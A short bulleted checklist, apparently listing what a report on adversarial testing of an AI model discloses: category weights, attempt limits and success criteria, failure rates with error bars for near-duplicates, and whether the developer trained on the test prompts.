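- the categories and weights, the reasons for them, and whether the tester fixed them before seeing the results
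- how many attempts the tester allowed and what counted as a success
- the number of prompts and the failure rate in each category, with error bars that account for near-duplicates
- whether the developer had already used any of the prompts to train or repair the model
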